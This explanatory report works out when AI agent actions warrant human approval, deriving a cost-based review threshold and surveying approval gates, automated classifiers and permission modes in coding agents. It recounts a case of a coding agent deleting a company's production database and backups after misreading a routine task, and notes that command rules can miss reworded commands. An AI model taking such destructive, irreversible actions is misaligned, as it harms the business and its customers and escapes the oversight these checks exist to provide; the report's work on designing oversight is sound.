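# Expected-loss models for setting human review thresholds on AI agent actions

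## What a review threshold is

A review threshold is the level of risk above which an AI agent's action has to wait for a person's approval. Companies now let agents issue refunds, edit customer records and change software, often faster than an employee could follow, and somebody has to decide which actions a person should review beforehand. One way to decide is to use an expected-loss model, which compares the harm a review is likely to prevent with the working time it takes and the delay it causes.

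Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) defines an agent as an AI system with tools for doing things, such as running code or sending messages. From here on, an action means one step by an agent that changes something outside it, such as a payment, a deletion or an email to a customer, but not looking up an invoice. Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) makes the same distinction in its *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), guidance for companies that deploy agents, noting that an agent that can only read a database cannot alter it, whatever mistakes it makes.

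Most agent actions are harmless or easy to reverse. Anthropic had Claude classify 998,481 tool calls (single uses of a tool, including reads) from its customers' traffic, and only 0.8% appeared irreversible. The figure is rough because Claude judged each call in isolation, but if it is accurate, about 8,000 calls in the sample could not be undone. A review threshold should send the dangerous ones among these to a person without requiring anyone to review the other 990,000.

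An approval gate is the point where an action waits until a person accepts or rejects it. In Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, the gate is an on-screen prompt. In Anthropic's example, the agent is about to run a project's tests, and the prompt shows the exact command with a short description and asks whether to proceed. The user can accept, accept and stop further questions about that kind of command, hand the decisions to an automated check, or refuse. Stopping further questions in effect moves the threshold for that kind of command, because Claude Code saves the answer and applies it to later sessions in the same repository.

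### The terms, in a packing room

Suppose a clerk at a small online shop puts the wrong address on one parcel in a hundred. The error probability, which is the chance that a proposed action should not go ahead, is then 1%. Each misaddressed parcel costs the shop $30 in postage and replacement goods, and this is the harm. Multiplying the two gives the expected loss, 30 cents per parcel. This is an average over thousands of parcels, most of which lose nothing while about one in a hundred loses $30.

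The owner could read every label before the van leaves. The review cost is her two minutes, plus whatever the shop loses because the van leaves later. Parcels that go to the van without her check are auto-approved.

Her check can go wrong in two ways. If she lets through a parcel with a wrong label, that is a missed error. If she holds back a correctly addressed parcel because the street name looks odd, that is a false rejection, and a customer waits an extra day.

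### The running example

This report uses one company as its example throughout, with invented figures. The company's agent does three things, each of which can go wrong. It may refund a customer who was owed nothing. It may change a supplier's bank details because of a forged email, so that the next payments go to a thief. It may delete a database table (a set of stored records) that everyone thought was unused but another program still needed.

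| Action | Error probability | Harm if the action is wrong |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Refund of 40 dollars | 2% | 40 dollars |
| Change of a supplier's bank details | 0.5% | 25,000 dollars |
| Deletion of a database table thought unused | 0.05% | 200,000 dollars |

Every review costs 5 dollars, whatever the action. Of that, 4 dollars pays for four minutes of an employee's time at 60 dollars an hour, and 1 dollar covers the delay.

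### Why both extremes fail

Reviewing a hundred refunds costs the company 500 dollars. About two of them are wrong, and catching both saves 80 dollars, so the company would lose less by paying the two wrong refunds than by reviewing all hundred.

Changes to bank details are worth reviewing. About five in a thousand are wrong, and those five cost $125,000 if nobody catches them, while reviewing all thousand costs $5,000. Deletions are worth reviewing too, although a team could easily stop checking them because only one in two thousand is wrong on average. That one deletion costs $200,000, while reviewing all two thousand costs $10,000. These figures are for a reviewer who stops every wrong action and no correct ones, and real reviewers are less accurate.

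Reviewing everything also uses up attention. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that developers face dozens or hundreds of approval decisions a day and that users approve 97% of the prompts. Most of those commands were probably safe, so a high approval rate is to be expected, but Anthropic takes a rate that high as a sign that many people click through without reading. If so, the prompts still interrupt users but protect them much less than they appear to.

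Review also involves waiting. *Auto mode for Claude Code*, Anthropic's March 2026 announcement of the automated alternative, points out that a developer who must approve every file change and command cannot start a large task and walk away. People seem to oversee long jobs less closely. In the tool-call study, 87% of calls on the simplest tasks had some form of human involvement, compared with 67% on complex ones. Anthropic's explanation is partly that approving each step becomes less practical as the number of steps grows, and partly that experienced users, who grant more independence, may bring the harder tasks. IMDA considers continuous human oversight of every agent workflow impractical at scale.

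A company that reviews nothing avoids all of this until an agent makes an expensive mistake. In April 2026 a coding agent deleted the production database and backups of PocketOS, which runs a rental management platform. According to the OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026), the agent had misinterpreted a routine task, and the outage lasted 30 hours. The deletion took nine seconds, which is too short for someone watching a screen to step in. Requiring approval before the command ran would have given a person the chance to refuse it.

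Tom's Hardware's *Claude-powered AI coding agent deletes entire company database in 9 seconds* reports that the founder, Jer Crane, also blamed the cloud provider. By his account, its system wiped the backups once the main database was gone. The same command would have done far less damage at a company with a separate copy of the data, so an estimate of harm has to account for the surrounding systems as well as the action.

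Both failures come from treating all actions alike. Amazon Web Services' *AGENTREL02-BP05 Establish tiered human oversight and approval workflows* recommends sorting actions by impact and reversibility. Low-risk, reversible actions run automatically, medium-risk actions run with notice to an operator, and high-risk or irreversible actions wait for approval.

Dayos, a Singapore automation company whose case appears in IMDA's framework, sorted its internal IT requests in a similar way. Its agent handles 60% of requests, such as password resets, without an engineer. For another 30%, such as repairs to the links between business systems, the agent proposes a fix and an engineer must approve it. The agent does not handle the remaining 10%, which include production deployments and security changes.

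Dayos drew these lines by asking how bad a mistake would be, whether anyone could undo it, and whether humans could realistically review each step. These questions cover harm and, loosely, review cost, but not how often the agent is wrong, which an expected-loss model also needs.

### Before or after, person or software

Having a person review an action before it runs is usually the most expensive check per action. The reviewer can find out things that aren't in the agent's records, for instance by calling the supplier on a number already on file. But the action has to wait for the reviewer, who may be unavailable. AWS therefore advises setting a time limit, after which the request goes to a second reviewer or the system falls back on a safe default.

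An automated check also happens before the action, but a model or rule, rather than a person, allows or blocks it. A spending limit on a company card is one example. Claude Code uses a second AI model, which Anthropic calls the classifier, to read the user's messages and the proposed action. By default, it blocks actions such as mass deletions in cloud storage and sending sensitive data to outside addresses. Each check adds a short delay and some computation.

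Anthropic warned at launch that Claude Code's classifier might allow risky actions when the user's intention was unclear, and that it would occasionally block harmless ones. If the classifier wrongly blocks an action, the user can approve and retry it. Claude Code also goes back to asking the user for approval after three blocks in a row or twenty in total.

The third possibility is to review actions after they have run, which delays nothing. At Dayos, a designated reviewer checks a cross-section of the fully automated requests every two weeks. The company can correct any problems the reviewer finds because it lets the agent work alone only where every action is reversible.

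Without that condition, a later check loses much of its value. Claude Code takes snapshots of the files it edits so that users can restore them, but Anthropic warns that this does not undo changes made through shell commands, the typed instructions that an operating system carries out. In the running example, a later check might let the company recover a wrong 40-dollar refund, but it cannot restore a deleted table that has no copy. A later check is still useful when the loss is permanent, because it shows the company how often its agent makes mistakes in actions that nobody reviewed beforehand.

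Companies can combine these checks. AWS automatically filters out clear policy violations before human review, so reviewers spend their time on ambiguous cases. In Claude Code, a user can write an "ask" rule that forces a prompt for chosen commands while the classifier handles everything else. Such rules can miss commands. Anthropic gives the example of a rule for uploading code to a shared repository that matches the usual form of the command but not the same command written another way.

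### Permission modes in current coding agents

Claude Code offers these arrangements as permission modes, which set what the agent may do in a session without asking first. Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode* lists six.

| Mode | What runs without a prompt | Main check |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Manual | File reads in the working folders and a few other harmless steps | A person, before the action |
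| acceptEdits | Reads, file edits and common file commands | A person, after the edits; before most other commands |
| plan | Reads, plus commands that the classifier approves where it is available | A person, who approves a plan before editing starts |
| auto | Everything, subject to background safety checks | The classifier, before the action |
| dontAsk | Reads in the working folders and tools approved in advance | Fixed rules; Claude Code refuses what would otherwise need a prompt |
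| bypassPermissions | Almost everything | Almost none |

Anthropic began moving users from human approval to the automated check in August 2026, and sessions in a terminal or in the code editor VS Code now start in auto mode by default. Anthropic still advises people to review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves. It recommends dontAsk for scripts that run unattended, and bypassPermissions only inside isolated environments, where a mistake cannot affect anything important.

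Some actions never count as routine. Claude Code detects certain commands that would delete a critical location, such as a user's whole home folder, and no mode approves them automatically, although a user of bypassPermissions can turn off the prompt for these commands.

OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security* describes two controls on Codex, the company's coding agent. A sandbox limits what the agent can technically reach, and an approval policy determines when it must stop and ask. Approval requests go to the user unless a setting sends eligible ones to a reviewer agent. That agent reviews only actions that already needed approval, so work inside the sandbox continues without an extra check. OpenAI advises against the full-access setting, which removes both the sandbox and the approvals.

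Users of either product choose settings mainly by type of action and by what the agent can access, without having to state an error probability or a harm in dollars. A programmer who knows her own project can probably manage without those figures, but the company with the refunds, the bank details and the old tables would have much less information for its decision.

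## Working out the threshold from error chance, harm and review cost

For each kind of action, the company in the running example has an estimate of how often the agent is wrong, what a mistake costs and what a review costs. If the reviewer never makes a mistake, these three figures are enough to determine which actions a person should review.

A proposed action has error probability p, harm L and review cost c. If the company auto-approves it, the expected loss is pL.

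If a person reviews the action first, the company pays c whatever the reviewer finds. A perfect reviewer passes every correct action and stops every wrong one, so there is nothing more to pay. Review is therefore cheaper when

pL > c, or equivalently p > c/L

The review threshold is an error probability of c/L. When p equals c/L, the two choices have the same expected loss. The benefit of the action doesn't affect the threshold, because a correct action goes ahead either way and c already includes the loss from delaying it.

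| Action | Error probability | Expected loss without review | Threshold (c/L) | Cheaper choice |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Refund of $40 | 2% | $0.80 | 12.5% | Auto-approve |
| Change of a supplier's bank details | 0.5% | $125 | 0.02% | Review |
| Deletion of a database table thought unused | 0.05% | $100 | 0.0025% | Review |

The table uses the company's review cost of $5. The estimates behind the table can be quite rough. Changes to bank details would still be worth reviewing if the agent made one-twentieth as many mistakes as the company estimates, and refunds would be worth reviewing only if it made more than six times as many.

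The company can also solve the inequality for the harm, which gives L > c/p. At an error probability of 2%, a refund is worth reviewing once it exceeds $250. This threshold is right only if large refunds are mistaken as often as small ones. If dishonest customers tend to ask for larger sums, the company should set it lower.

### Why one confidence cut-off fails

A simpler policy would be to ask a person whenever the agent is less than 99% sure. If the agent's confidence is perfectly accurate, this means reviewing every action with an error probability above 1%. The company would then review all the refunds and none of the bank changes or deletions, when it should do the reverse.

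Suppose the agent proposes 1,000 refunds, 40 changes to bank details and 4 deletions in a month. The table gives the expected cost of each policy, counting both reviews and uncaught mistakes.

| Policy | What a person reviews | Expected monthly cost |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No review | Nothing | $6,200 |
| Cut-off at 1% | Refunds | $10,400 |
| Cut-off at 0.1% | Refunds and bank details | $5,600 |
| Cut-off at 0.01% | Everything | $5,220 |
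| Separate threshold c/L for each action | Bank details and deletions | $1,020 |

No single cut-off can bring the cost below $5,220. Refunds are the most likely of the three to be wrong, so any cut-off low enough to catch a forged change of bank details also sends a thousand refunds to a human reviewer.

*Removable Defects* (Qian, 2026), a paper on specialized systems that hand over tasks outside their competence, calls the threshold "an economic quantity, not an engineering constant". The same detector should hand over more cases as the possible loss grows, even though neither the detector nor the tasks have become less reliable. Qian concludes that a system is badly built if its owner cannot adjust the threshold when the stakes change.

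### Where the rule comes from

C. K. Chow developed this rule for character-recognition machines, first in 1957 and then in *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (1970). A machine that could not read a character clearly could either guess or decline to answer, and declining became known as the reject option. The 1970 paper also gives a general relation between the share of cases a system rejects and the share it gets wrong, so a designer can see how many errors each additional rejection prevents.

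Charoenphakdee, Cui and colleagues (2021), in *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification*, state Chow's rule in its usual modern form. A wrong answer has a loss of 1, a correct answer has a loss of 0, and declining has a loss of c, which is below one half. The system should decline when the probability of its most likely answer is 1 − c or less. If declining has a loss of 0.2, the system answers only when that probability is above 80%. This is the company's rule with the harm set to 1.

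For other costs, Guan, Zhang and colleagues (2018), in *Abstaining Classification When Error Costs are Unequal and Unknown*, give the ratio that determines the threshold: (cost of declining − cost of a correct answer) / (cost of an error − cost of a correct answer). If correct answers cost nothing, the ratio is c/L. Cheng, Cao and colleagues (2023), in *Regression with Cost-based Rejection*, write the cost of declining as a function of the case, so the threshold also varies by case. A company would need that version if checking a deletion took an engineer an hour and checking a refund took a clerk four minutes.

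Chow's rule treats the cost of declining as given. In 1966, Ronald Howard asked how much it is worth paying to find something out. His paper, reprinted in Howard and Matheson's *Readings on the Principles and Applications of Decision Analysis* (1984), works through an example of a company bidding for a contract. The company is unsure of its own costs, which could be anything from 0 to 1, and of the lowest rival bid, which could be anything from 0 to 2. With no further information, its best bid earns an expected profit of 27/96. Learning its own costs exactly would raise the expected profit by only 1/96, while learning the lowest rival bid exactly would raise it by 27/96. The rival bid is worth much more to know, although its range is only twice as wide, because knowing it lets the company decide whether it wins the contract.

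Howard used a clairvoyant, who has perfect knowledge, to set an upper limit on what any real investigation can be worth. The same limit applies to review. If a refund would otherwise be auto-approved, knowing for certain whether it is correct is worth 80 cents, so a $5 review costs more than it can save, however good the reviewer is.

A diagnostic test is the medical equivalent of a review. In *The Threshold Approach to Clinical Decision Making*, Pauker and Kassirer (1980) considered a doctor who can withhold treatment, treat at once or test first. They derived two thresholds for the probability of disease. The doctor withholds treatment below the lower one (the testing threshold), treats without testing above the higher one (the test-treatment threshold), and tests in between. Outside that middle range, the chance that a test would change the decision is too small to justify the test's risk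 and trouble. Their formulas also include the test's reliability and the harm it can do to the patient, which are not in c/L.

The 1980 derivation treats a test's accuracy as fixed. Mungan objects in *The Undertesting Bias in Clinical Decision Making* that many tests return a number, and that the best cutoff for calling it abnormal depends on how likely the disease was before the test. Ignoring this leads doctors to test too little. Human review may work in a similar way, since reviewers can ask for more evidence when an action looked suspicious from the start. If so, a company that assumes a fixed accuracy for its reviewers would also review too little.

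*Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (Horvitz, 1999) describes LookOut, a Microsoft program that read an incoming email, estimated the probability that the user wanted to schedule a meeting, and then opened the calendar, asked the user or did nothing. Horvitz assigned a value to each combination of what the program did and what the user wanted, and calculated the probabilities at which the best choice changed. These thresholds depended on the user's situation. An unwanted calendar window is more annoying to someone concentrating on another task, so LookOut should require a higher probability before opening one. Someone in a hurry loses more when the program fails to help, so LookOut should act at a lower probability.

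LookOut also let users set the thresholds directly. Horvitz notes that anyone who does this is still assuming some set of costs and benefits, even if they never write it down. The company can use this to test a proposed threshold. If it pays $5 to review each action with an error probability above 1%, it is treating every mistake as a $500 loss. That is more than twelve times the harm of a wrong refund and one fiftieth of the harm of a forged change of bank details.

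*The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning* (Elkan, 2001) sets out the cost of each decision under each possible true state in a table, and recommends the decision with the lowest expected cost. That decision can go against the most likely explanation. For example, a bank may sensibly refuse a large card payment that is probably legitimate.

In Elkan's illustration, approving a legitimate payment earns the bank 2% of the amount, and approving a fraudulent one loses the whole amount. Refusing a legitimate payment costs $20 in annoyance to the customer, while refusing a fraudulent one is worth $20 because it may prevent further fraud. With these figures, the bank should refuse a $100 payment if the probability of fraud is above about 15%, but a $10,000 payment if above about 2%. The threshold never falls below roughly 2%, however large the payment, because the bank's fee grows along with the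 potential loss.

### Execute, ask or refuse

The company's third option is to refuse an action without asking anyone. This takes no reviewer time, but if the action was correct, the company loses the action's value, V. The expected cost of refusing is therefore (1 − p)V, where 1 − p is the probability that the action was correct.

The computer scientist Y. Y. Yao developed a general theory of such choices, called three-way decisions. The University of Regina's *Papers on three-way decisions and decision-theoretic rough sets (DTRS)* describes two thresholds, alpha and beta, which Yao computes from the losses associated with accepting, rejecting and deferring. For an agent, accepting means executing the action and deferring means asking a person.

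Suppose refusing a genuine change of bank details costs the company $50 in late-payment fees and phone calls. With a perfect reviewer, the loss table is as follows.

| Choice | Loss if the change is correct | Loss if the change is wrong |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Execute | $0 | $25,000 |
| Ask a person | $5 | $5 |
| Refuse | $50 | $0 |

On average, executing costs 25,000p, asking costs 5, and refusing costs 50(1 − p). Executing and asking cost the same when 25,000p = 5, which gives p = 0.02%. Asking and refusing cost the same when 5 = 50(1 − p), which gives p = 90%. The company should execute when p is below 0.02%, ask when it is between 0.02% and 90%, and refuse when it is above 90%. Yao's thresholds use the probability that the change is correct, so alpha is 99.98% and beta is 10%.

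At the usual error probability of 0.5%, executing would cost $125, asking for a review $5 and refusing $49.75, so the company asks. If a change comes from an address the company has already linked to fraud, the error probability might be 95%. Refusing would then cost $2.50, half the price of a review, so the company would refuse.

The range of error probabilities in which asking is best can disappear. If wrongly refusing a refund cost the company only $5, refusing would never cost more than a review, so no refund would be worth asking about. The company would execute refunds with an error probability below about 11% and refuse the rest. In general, a perfect review is worth the smaller of pL and (1 − p)V, because without the reviewer the company would choose the cheaper of executing and refusing.

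Filling in the table is harder than calculating the threshold from it. Liu, Yao and Li call estimating the losses a main difficulty in applying Yao's model. Elkan warns against measuring different entries from different baselines. For example, if the company recorded a $25,000 loss for executing a forged change and a $25,000 gain for refusing it, it would count the same money twice.

### A robot that can act or ask

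*When Should a Failing Robot Ask?* (Pathak and Krishna, 2026) applies the calculation to a simulated robot arm that has just failed at a task, for example by dropping an object. The robot can act on its own diagnosis or first ask a person one question. Costs are in units of one retry. A correct repair costs 1. A wrong repair costs 11, which is 10 more, because the robot has to carry it out, undo it and start again. A question costs 3.

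They use p for the chance that the robot's diagnosis is right, the reverse of the error probability used so far. The expected cost of acting is

p × 1 + (1 − p) × 11 = 11 − 10p

The person who answers is imperfect. In the simulation, a script names the true cause 80% of the time, gives an unhelpful answer 15% of the time and names a wrong cause 5% of the time. After an unhelpful answer, the robot falls back on its own diagnosis. The expected cost of asking is

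3 + 0.80 × 1 + 0.15 × (11 − 10p) + 0.05 × 11 = 6 − 1.5p

Acting and asking have the same expected loss when p, the probability that the robot is right, is about 0.59. A robot that is right 40% of the time should ask, because its expected loss is 7.0 if it acts and 5.4 if it asks. A robot that is right 80% of the time should act, because the losses are then 3.0 and 4.8.

The break-even error probability is about 41%. If the person always answered correctly, it would be c/L, the cost of a question divided by the extra cost of a wrong repair, which is 30%. The actual figure is higher because the person sometimes gives wrong or unhelpful answers.

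Pathak and Krishna also varied the price of a question.

| Cost of a question | Ask if the chance of being right is below | Equivalent error probability |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 82% | Above 18% |
| 3 | 59% | Above 41% |
| 6 | 24% | Above 76% |
| 10 | Never ask | None |

If asking a question carries a penalty of 10, even a robot that is certain to be wrong should not ask. Acting would result in a loss of 11, and asking would still leave an expected loss of 3 from the repair, so asking reduces the loss by at most 8.

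They then tested whether six open vision-language models, which take images and text as input, would make these choices when told the costs. On dropped objects, the two models they examined most closely diagnosed the cause correctly about 32% of the time when forced to answer. At that accuracy, a model should ask when the cost of a question is 1 or 3 and act when it is 6 or 10. None of the six switched from asking to acting in this way as the cost rose. Qwen2.5-VL always asked, whatever the cost, and Llama asked in only 19% to 29% of cases, even when the cost was low.

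Giving a model the threshold did not solve the problem because, although the arithmetic was sound, the probabilities the models supplied for it were useless. On dropped objects, Qwen2.5-VL gave a confidence of 50 in every case, while Cosmos-Reason2 gave 100 in every case, including those where it had answered that the cause could not be determined. When the prompt told Cosmos-Reason2 to ask whenever its chance of being right was below the threshold, it asked in only 11% of cases.

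These models are fairly small, with 7 to 16 billion parameters, and each kind of failure had only 35 or 36 test cases, so the result may not hold for the strongest current systems. Pathak and Krishna recommend basing the decision on accuracy measured in advance and on explicit costs, and ignoring the model's stated confidence. This remedy doesn't depend on the model's size.

They also let the robot consult a text summary of the forces recorded at its wrist and gripper, at a cost of 0.5, instead of asking a person. When a question to a person cost 6 or more, consulting the summary was the best choice for four of the six models. The other two gained nothing, one because it could not use the summary and the other because it could not combine the summary with its camera images. A company should compare human review with lower-cost ways of getting the same information, such as an automated lookup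 of a supplier's number, and test whether its agent can use the result.

### What the rule assumes

The c/L rule assumes the reviewer is always right. A reviewer who misses some wrong actions prevents less harm for the same $5, so the threshold has to rise, as it does for the robot. It must rise further if the reviewer also blocks correct actions.

The rule also applies to each action separately. Deleting a table or its only copy does little damage while the other exists, but an agent that deletes both destroys the data. Two reviewers who each saw only one deletion might reasonably approve both. Mistakes can also share a cause. If one thief has sent forged emails in the names of ten suppliers, discovering the first forgery should make the company suspicious of the other nine, so that first review is worth more than the expected loss from that one action suggests.

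Comparing averages makes sense for a company that is indifferent to risk, meaning it has no preference between a certain loss of $100 and a 1-in-2,000 chance of losing $200,000. In a 1967 follow-up paper, also in the collection edited by Howard and Matheson, Howard argues that few decision-makers would be satisfied with the expected return alone, and that most would want to see the probability of each possible result. A small firm that could not survive a $200,000 loss has good reason to review deletions even when review costs slightly more, on average, than it saves.

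Finally, the company has to know p, L and c. This assumption usually fails first, and p is the hardest of the three to know. The company can estimate c by timing its reviewers and L by looking up what a past mistake cost, but p, the error probability, is a forecast about an action that has not happened yet. Guan and colleagues consider it impossible in practice to know such probabilities exactly, and *Multiple Reject Thresholds* shows that Chow's rule no longer gives the best trade-off between errors and rejections when the probabilities contain errors. The paper proposes a separate threshold for each class of case and reports better results on satellite and aerial images.

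The chance of error is hardest to estimate for rare actions. The company expects one mistake in 2,000 deletions, but at four deletions a month it would need more than forty years to see that many. Its figure of 0.05% is therefore close to a guess. It can still decide to review deletions, because the threshold for skipping review is one mistake in 40,000 and nobody could show that the agent is that reliable.

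Qian argues that past records are a poor guide to how often rare disasters happen, and so prefers to limit the possible loss. If a tested backup reduced the harm of a wrong deletion from $200,000 to $2,000, the expected loss would fall to $1 and the threshold would rise to 0.25%. The company could then stop reviewing deletions even if errors were several times more likely than it had estimated.

With refunds, the company has the opposite problem: it handles a thousand a month, so it will soon learn that about 2% are wrong, but not which ones. Suppose an automated check could pick out 50 refunds that included 10 of the 20 wrong ones. The error rate among those 50 would be 20%, well above the 12.5% threshold, and reviewing them would cost $250 and save $400. If the check's scores were as uninformative as the robot models' stated confidence, the 50 refunds it picked would contain about one mistake,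 and reviewing them would cost $250 and save about $40.

The scores can be useful even if they are not accurate probabilities. Elkan observes that naive Bayesian classifiers, a simple kind of statistical model, tend to give probabilities that are too extreme but still rank cases in roughly the right order. The company could therefore rank its refunds by score, check a sample at each level, and start reviewing at the score where more than one in eight is wrong.

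## Putting harm and reviewer time on one scale

The threshold c/L divides the cost of a review by a harm, so both must be in the same unit. To compare four minutes of a clerk's time with a $25,000 fraud, someone has to decide what a minute is worth. The company in the running example pays $60 an hour, or a dollar a minute, so its $5 review cost is equivalent to 5 minutes. A forged change of bank details costs $25,000, equivalent to 25,000 minutes. The threshold is 0.02% in either unit.

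The choice of unit doesn't affect the threshold, because only the ratio of harm to reviewer time matters. *Act or Escalate?* (DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju, 2026) uses only this ratio to derive the same rule for language models. If a wrong prediction is four times as bad as handing the case to a person, a model with accurate probabilities should hand over whenever it is less than 75% sure. The company wouldn't need a unit if it knew that one forged change is as bad as 5,000 reviews. Hardly anyone can judge that directly, so it has to calculate both figures from parts it can look up.

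### Money, minutes or severity points

Dollars are a suitable unit for the company because thieves take money and because a manager can compare the price of a review with that of a backup or an insurance policy. Minutes suit work in which a mistake mainly takes up somebody's time, as when a colleague has to find and correct a wrong figure in a report. *Counting the Bandages* (Lijo, 2026), a paper on measuring the time AI saves, keeps minutes and dollars separate because the exchange rate between them depends on the setting. For example, the company needs two rates if a clerk reviews the refunds and a database engineer reviews the deletions.

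Severity points are the third candidate. Suppose the company's security team has scored the three mistakes from 0 to 10, and a manager multiplies each score by the error probability.

| Action | Error probability | Severity score | Probability × score | Probability × dollars |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Refund | 2% | 2 | 0.040 | $0.80 |
| Change of bank details | 0.5% | 7 | 0.035 | $125 |
| Deletion of a table | 0.05% | 9 | 0.0045 | $100 |

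Refunds are the riskiest of the three actions by score but the least risky in dollars, by a factor of more than a hundred. The scores put the harms in the right order but don't measure how much worse one is than another. A score of 7 is three and a half times a score of 2, while $25,000 is 625 times $40. Another team could keep the same order but choose scores of 1, 8 and 10. The products would then be 0.02, 0.04 and 0.005, and bank changes would come first, so the two teams would review different actions even though they agree about which mistakes are worse.

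Even with a good set of scores, the manager can't compare 0.04 to anything, because a review has no severity score. A team can fix this by giving the points a set meaning. For example, a score of 0 could mean $1, with each added point multiplying the amount by ten. A forged bank change then scores 4.4, and anyone can convert that back to $25,000 before multiplying.

*Which AI Use Cases Deserve a Pilot?* (2026) makes a similar point about risk tiers, which rank uses of AI without showing whether a safeguard stops enough unsafe actions. It therefore also calculates yearly loss by multiplying the number of actions by the share that are unsafe, the share of those that nobody stops, and the loss from each one. In its example, a small pilot needs no safeguard. At the proposed volume, the company would have to stop about 75% of unsafe attempts, but reviewing a sample stops only about 31%.

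Points can still help to sort actions. The guard in *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) gives each proposed action a risk score from 0 to 100 and sends any action that scores above a cut-off to a person. The cut-off comes from a separate table of losses, which classes letting a dangerous action through as a catastrophe and stopping a safe one as an annoyance.

### What goes into the harm

The company's two large harms break down as follows, again with invented figures.

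| Part of the harm | Forged bank details | Wrong deletion |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Direct loss | $21,000 | $10,000 |
| Repair | $1,000 | $40,000 |
| Downtime | $0 | $120,000 |
| Third parties | $1,000 | $20,000 |
| Legal cost | $2,000 | $10,000 |
| Total | $25,000 | $200,000 |

The direct loss on the bank change is two invoices of $14,000, less the $7,000 that the bank recovers. For the deletion, it is the price of buying some of the data again. Repair is 400 hours of engineering at $100 an hour. Downtime is 30 hours, the length of the PocketOS outage, at $4,000 an hour in lost sales. If the company had counted only the data, it would have missed most of the harm of a deletion.

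Losses to third parties are easy to leave out because the company may never receive a bill for them. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (Darapaneni, Padmaja K and Gnana Chaithra D, 2026) treats them as an externality, a harm to people who had no part in the decision. Legal liability shifts some of these losses back to the company, but only if somebody can trace the harm to the company's agent. A company that bases its threshold only on its own losses will therefore review too few actions from the point of view of its customers and suppliers. If it includes their losses, it should count any compensation it pays them only once.

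One wrong action can also lead to others. Darapaneni and colleagues describe a purchasing agent that misreads a vendor's page and places forty orders before anyone looks, where a clerk making the same mistake would place one. They multiply the chance of failure by the value at risk, the agent's authority and the number of steps the error reaches before someone catches it. They offer this as a way of thinking, not a measured law. The company can apply the idea more simply by estimating how many payments will go to the thief before the supplier complains.

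### What goes into the review cost

Reviewer time is easier to express in dollars than harm is. According to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Employer Costs for Employee Compensation* (2026), a full-time worker in US private industry cost an employer $54.00 per hour worked in June 2026. Wages and salaries made up $36.97 of that, and benefits such as paid leave and insurance made up the rest. Four minutes of reviewer time therefore cost $3.60, or $2.46 without benefits. The company's own rate of $60 per hour adds a little for software and office space.

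Four minutes is also a short review. Lijo reports that in GDPval, OpenAI's test of AI on professional tasks, an expert needed 109 minutes to review work that took 404 minutes to do by hand. At $54 an hour, that review costs about $98. The experts were reviewing whole documents, not single actions, but if a company lets an agent prepare a contract and then asks a lawyer to approve it, the review will cost much closer to $98 than to $5.

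An interruption takes more of a clerk's time than the review itself. If she needs another five minutes to get back into her work, the company's review cost doubles to $10, and so does every threshold. The company can estimate this lost time by comparing how much work its clerks get done on days with many review requests and days with few. Reviewing in batches reduces the interruptions but makes each action wait longer.

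The $1 for delay is an average. Most reviews delay nothing important, but perhaps one in 200 makes the company miss a $200 discount for paying early. The estimate assumes that a reviewer is free, but waits are longer when reviewers are busy.

### Where a harm figure can come from

Incident records give a first estimate of the loss. The FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center (IC3, 2026) received 24,768 complaints in 2025 of business email compromise, which includes fraud using forged bank details. Reported losses were $3 billion, or about $120,000 per complaint, almost five times the company's figure. Firms may be more likely to report large thefts, and a few very large ones can pull up the average, so the company may be right that its own loss would be smaller. The decision is the same with either figure, because replacing $25,000 with $120,000 lowers the threshold from 0.02% to about 0.004%,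 and the agent's error probability of 0.5% is far above both.

Records are more misleading when they describe a different kind of incident. SecureWorld's *2026 Cost of a Data Breach Report* (2026) gives IBM's latest global average cost of a data breach as $4.99 million, based on interviews tied to 602 breached organizations. A company that used this figure as the harm from emailing one customer's statement to the wrong address would review every statement email with more than a one-in-a-million chance of that error.

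A company with no past incidents to study can estimate the harm from a mistake by the work needed to fix it. For a deleted table, an engineer can restore a copy and time the work. This estimate leaves out any harm the mistake does before anyone finds it, and it can't be made for something that nobody can restore. Lijo made a version of this error in a benchmark he proposed in April 2026, which measured the harm from mistakes that reach a customer by the time needed to redo the work. He has since withdrawn the benchmark, partly because rework time doesn't measure the harm such mistakes do.

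Insurance premiums already put a price on risk, but a premium is closer to probability times harm than to harm alone, because it covers a year's expected claims plus the insurer's expenses and profit. Premiums also move with competition among insurers. S&P Global (2025) describes cyber insurance prices rising sharply in 2020 and 2021 because of ransomware, then falling in every quarter from the third quarter of 2023. *Global Commercial Insurance Rates Drop 4 Percent in Q4 2025* (2026) puts the fall in cyber prices in the fourth quarter of 2025 at 7% worldwide and 3% in the United States.

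*Cyber rates keep falling* (Snape, 2026) reports that US cyber insurance prices were still falling in September 2026, although claims were taking up a growing share of premiums. Commercial insurance prices as a whole were falling too, for the ninth quarter in a row, according to *Global Commercial Insurance Rates Drop 5% in Q3; Signs of Stabilization* (Hemenway, 2026). A company that based its estimate of harm on its premium would have raised its review threshold year after year without any evidence that mistakes had become less harmful.

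Insurance written specifically for AI provides even less evidence. Insurance Thought Leadership's *Insurers Struggle to Price AI Liability Coverage* describes a market with few early sellers and skeptics who think nobody can price the risk. CSIS's *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* expects insurers to exclude some or all uses of AI when policies are renewed. AgentInsured, an anonymous website and so a weak source, puts the price of $5 million of cover in 2026 at $15,000 to $45,000 a year. That is 0.3% to 0.9% of the sum insured, but a company cannot divide the premium among its agent's actions without already knowing which of them cause the losses.

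Asking the people who know the system is often the best a company can do, but the wording of the question matters. Suppose nine in ten wrong deletions would cost $20,000 each and the tenth, which hits the billing records, would cost $1.82 million. The average is $200,000, but an engineer asked what a wrong deletion usually costs will correctly answer $20,000. Asking for several possible outcomes and a rough probability for each is better, although for some harms no one can determine an average. *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* (2026) requires that harm and review cost be either estimated or set through a documented policy process, so that the source of each number can be traced later.

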